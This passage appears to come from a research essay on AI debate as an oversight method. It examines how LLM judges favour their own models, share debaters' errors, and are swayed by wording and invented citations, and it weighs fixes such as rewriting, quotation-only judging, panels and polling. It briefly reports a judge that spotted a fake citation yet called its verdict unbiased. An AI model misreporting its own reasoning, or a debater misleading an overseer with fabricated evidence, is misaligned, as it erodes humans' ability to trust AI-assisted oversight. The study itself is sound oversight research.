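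The cross-play debates from the same study show how a weak judge can seem to favour itself because its verdicts are closer to even. In one pairing, a GPT-3.5-Turbo debater won 30% of its debates against GPT-4-Turbo when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged, but only 18% when GPT-4-Turbo judged the same transcripts. This looks like self-preference by both judges, but GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts were also closer to even when neither debater was a GPT model. Between two versions of Claude 2.1, it picked the stronger one 56% of the time, compared with 63% for GPT-4-Turbo.

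GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 make a better comparison, and neither seems to have favoured itself when judging. Averaged over their six pairings, GPT-4-Turbo debaters won 55.2% of the time when Claude 2.1 judged and 52.7% when GPT-4-Turbo judged. The drafts that GPT-4-Turbo picked for Claude may have contributed to this difference, but the pattern was the same in the one pairing where both sides used their first drafts (60.7% with Claude 2.1 judging and 58.2% with GPT-4-Turbo judging). Khan and colleagues also found no clear sign that judges ranked debaters from their own base model more highly.

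A crossed design deals with unequal ability better than matching does. The experimenter generates self-play debates with two unrelated models, $M$ and $N$, and has both models judge both sets. Writing $\alpha(D,J)$ for judge $J$'s accuracy on debates between copies of $D$, as before, the effect of being related is

$$[\alpha(M,M)-\alpha(M,N)] - [\alpha(N,M)-\alpha(N,N)].$$

If $M$ is five points more accurate than $N$ on any debate, those five points appear in both brackets and cancel. The result adds the effects of each model judging its own copies, so half of it is the average effect per judge. The experimenter can also calculate this result separately for questions that each debating model gets right and wrong.

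Khan and colleagues came close to this design by having three judges score self-play debates from several models. GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate judge throughout, but they didn't report the crossed comparison.

### Reducing the effect of wording

Hiding the debaters' names, as most debate experiments do, costs almost nothing, but it only prevents the judge from reacting to names.

Rewriting both sides' arguments in a neutral style reduces differences in style and familiarity, and earlier experiments suggest that it can remove much of a judge's self-preference. It adds six model calls to a three-round debate, one for each argument. The bigger problem is that a rewrite can change an argument's meaning. If a debater writes that a ship's log "suggests" a mutiny and the rewrite changes "suggests" to "records", the argument becomes stronger without new evidence.

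It isn't always clear what counts as style. Yin and colleagues rewrote wrong answers to sound certain and correct ones to sound hesitant, and Claude Opus 4.6 still picked the correct answer 99.0% of the time. When they gave the wrong answers invented citations and scholarly jargon instead, its accuracy was 78.8%. A neutral rewrite that kept the citations would leave much of this problem, but removing all citations would also remove real evidence.

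Khan and colleagues tested a more drastic approach by showing GPT-4-Turbo only the debaters' quotations from the story. It judged much more accurately than when it also read their arguments. Showing only quotations removes nearly all of the debaters' own wording, but also their misleading claims, so the gain may have little to do with style. The approach also requires a source text that debaters can quote, which many questions don't have.

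Pooling verdicts from several newly generated debates should reduce the effect of random differences in familiarity, but not the effect of a consistent difference. In Khan and colleagues' human experiment, each judge read a new debate. Combining up to six judgements per question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. The researchers couldn't tell how much of this gain came from different debates and how much from different judges. Running more debates also costs more.

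An experimenter can also warn the judge about a bias or ask it to review its first verdict. Yin and colleagues tested both on three recent models and seven biases, including biases towards length, position and formatting. Reviewing the verdict improved results in 20 of 21 cases, by up to 15 points, though it required extra passes through the model. But when invented citations had misled Claude Opus 4.6, the review corrected only 28 of 106 mistakes, while a warning beforehand corrected 62. During the review, the model often identified a citation as fake but still labelled its verdict unbiased.

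Self-preference wasn't one of the seven biases, so it's unclear whether either method would reduce it. A judge may not detect that one argument reads more like its own writing as easily as it detects that one is longer. Using a judge trained to reason at length isn't a reliable solution either. Chen and colleagues, who carried out the AlpacaEval rewriting experiment, found that two such models still favoured their own answers, and not necessarily less than ordinary models.

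### Reducing the effect of shared beliefs

None of these changes to the text removes the judge's prior. If the experimenter has access to the judge's probabilities, they can subtract the log-odds the judge gave each answer before the debate from its log-odds afterwards. The verdict then depends only on how much the debate changed the judge's log-odds.

As in the earlier example of a judge without a prior, this method improves accuracy on questions where the judge starts out wrong but lowers overall accuracy if the prior is usually right. It also assumes that the prior doesn't affect how the judge reads the arguments, which may be false. In Carro and colleagues' experiment with false beliefs, some judges became even less accurate after the debate.

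An unrelated judge helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the debaters. Experimenters can easily check this by asking each candidate judge the questions without a debate and counting how many of the debaters' errors it repeats. This count is more informative than knowing who developed the judge, since judges from different model families can also share many errors. However, the judge that shares the fewest errors may be worse at following the debate.

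A panel of judges has the same limitation. Suppose $K$ judges each make a share $\varepsilon$ of errors, and the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$. Laddha and colleagues give the variance of the panel's error as proportional to

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{K}\,[1+(K-1)\rho].$$

With three judges, the variance is a third of a single judge's if their errors are independent, 47% if their errors have a correlation of 0.2, and 59% if the correlation is 0.39. If the judges always make the same errors, adding more of them doesn't reduce the variance.

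Voting can make a shared error worse. Suppose three judges decide by majority, and they share the prior from the worked example but otherwise vote independently. Overall accuracy rises from 81.5% to 85.1%, but on questions where they all start out wrong, it falls from 37.8% to 32.0%. If the judges' errors were independent of one another and of the debaters' errors, the majority would be right 91.0% of the time, even on questions the debaters' model gets wrong.

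Laddha and colleagues found almost no benefit from panels. They tested all ten possible panels of three drawn from their five best judges. The panels were between 88.82% and 89.61% accurate, while the best single judge, Phi-4, reached 89.55%. Only three panels beat Phi-4, and the best was ahead by 0.06 percentage points, a difference small enough to be chance, at three times the cost. Having judges discuss their verdicts was worse, as no group matched its strongest member working alone.

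The paper attributes the panel result to shared errors, but the experiment wasn't a good test of diverse panels. Three of the five judges were Phi-4 models and two were Qwen3 models, so every panel had at least two members from the same family. The five judges also had nearly identical accuracy on one commonsense benchmark, between 79.4% and 79.7%. The similar scores could reflect mistakes they all make or mistakes in the answer key, which no panel could correct. Unlike judges in a debate, the judges could see a reference answer.

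The choice of judges can still change the outcome. In *Who Judges Matters*, changing which model families were on the judging panel altered 18.5% of pairwise results compared with a panel balanced across all four families.

Polling one judge several times is simpler, and it raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by four points in Khan and colleagues' debates. Using more than three votes brought no further gain. But polling only reduces the randomness in one judge's verdicts, because every vote starts from the same prior.
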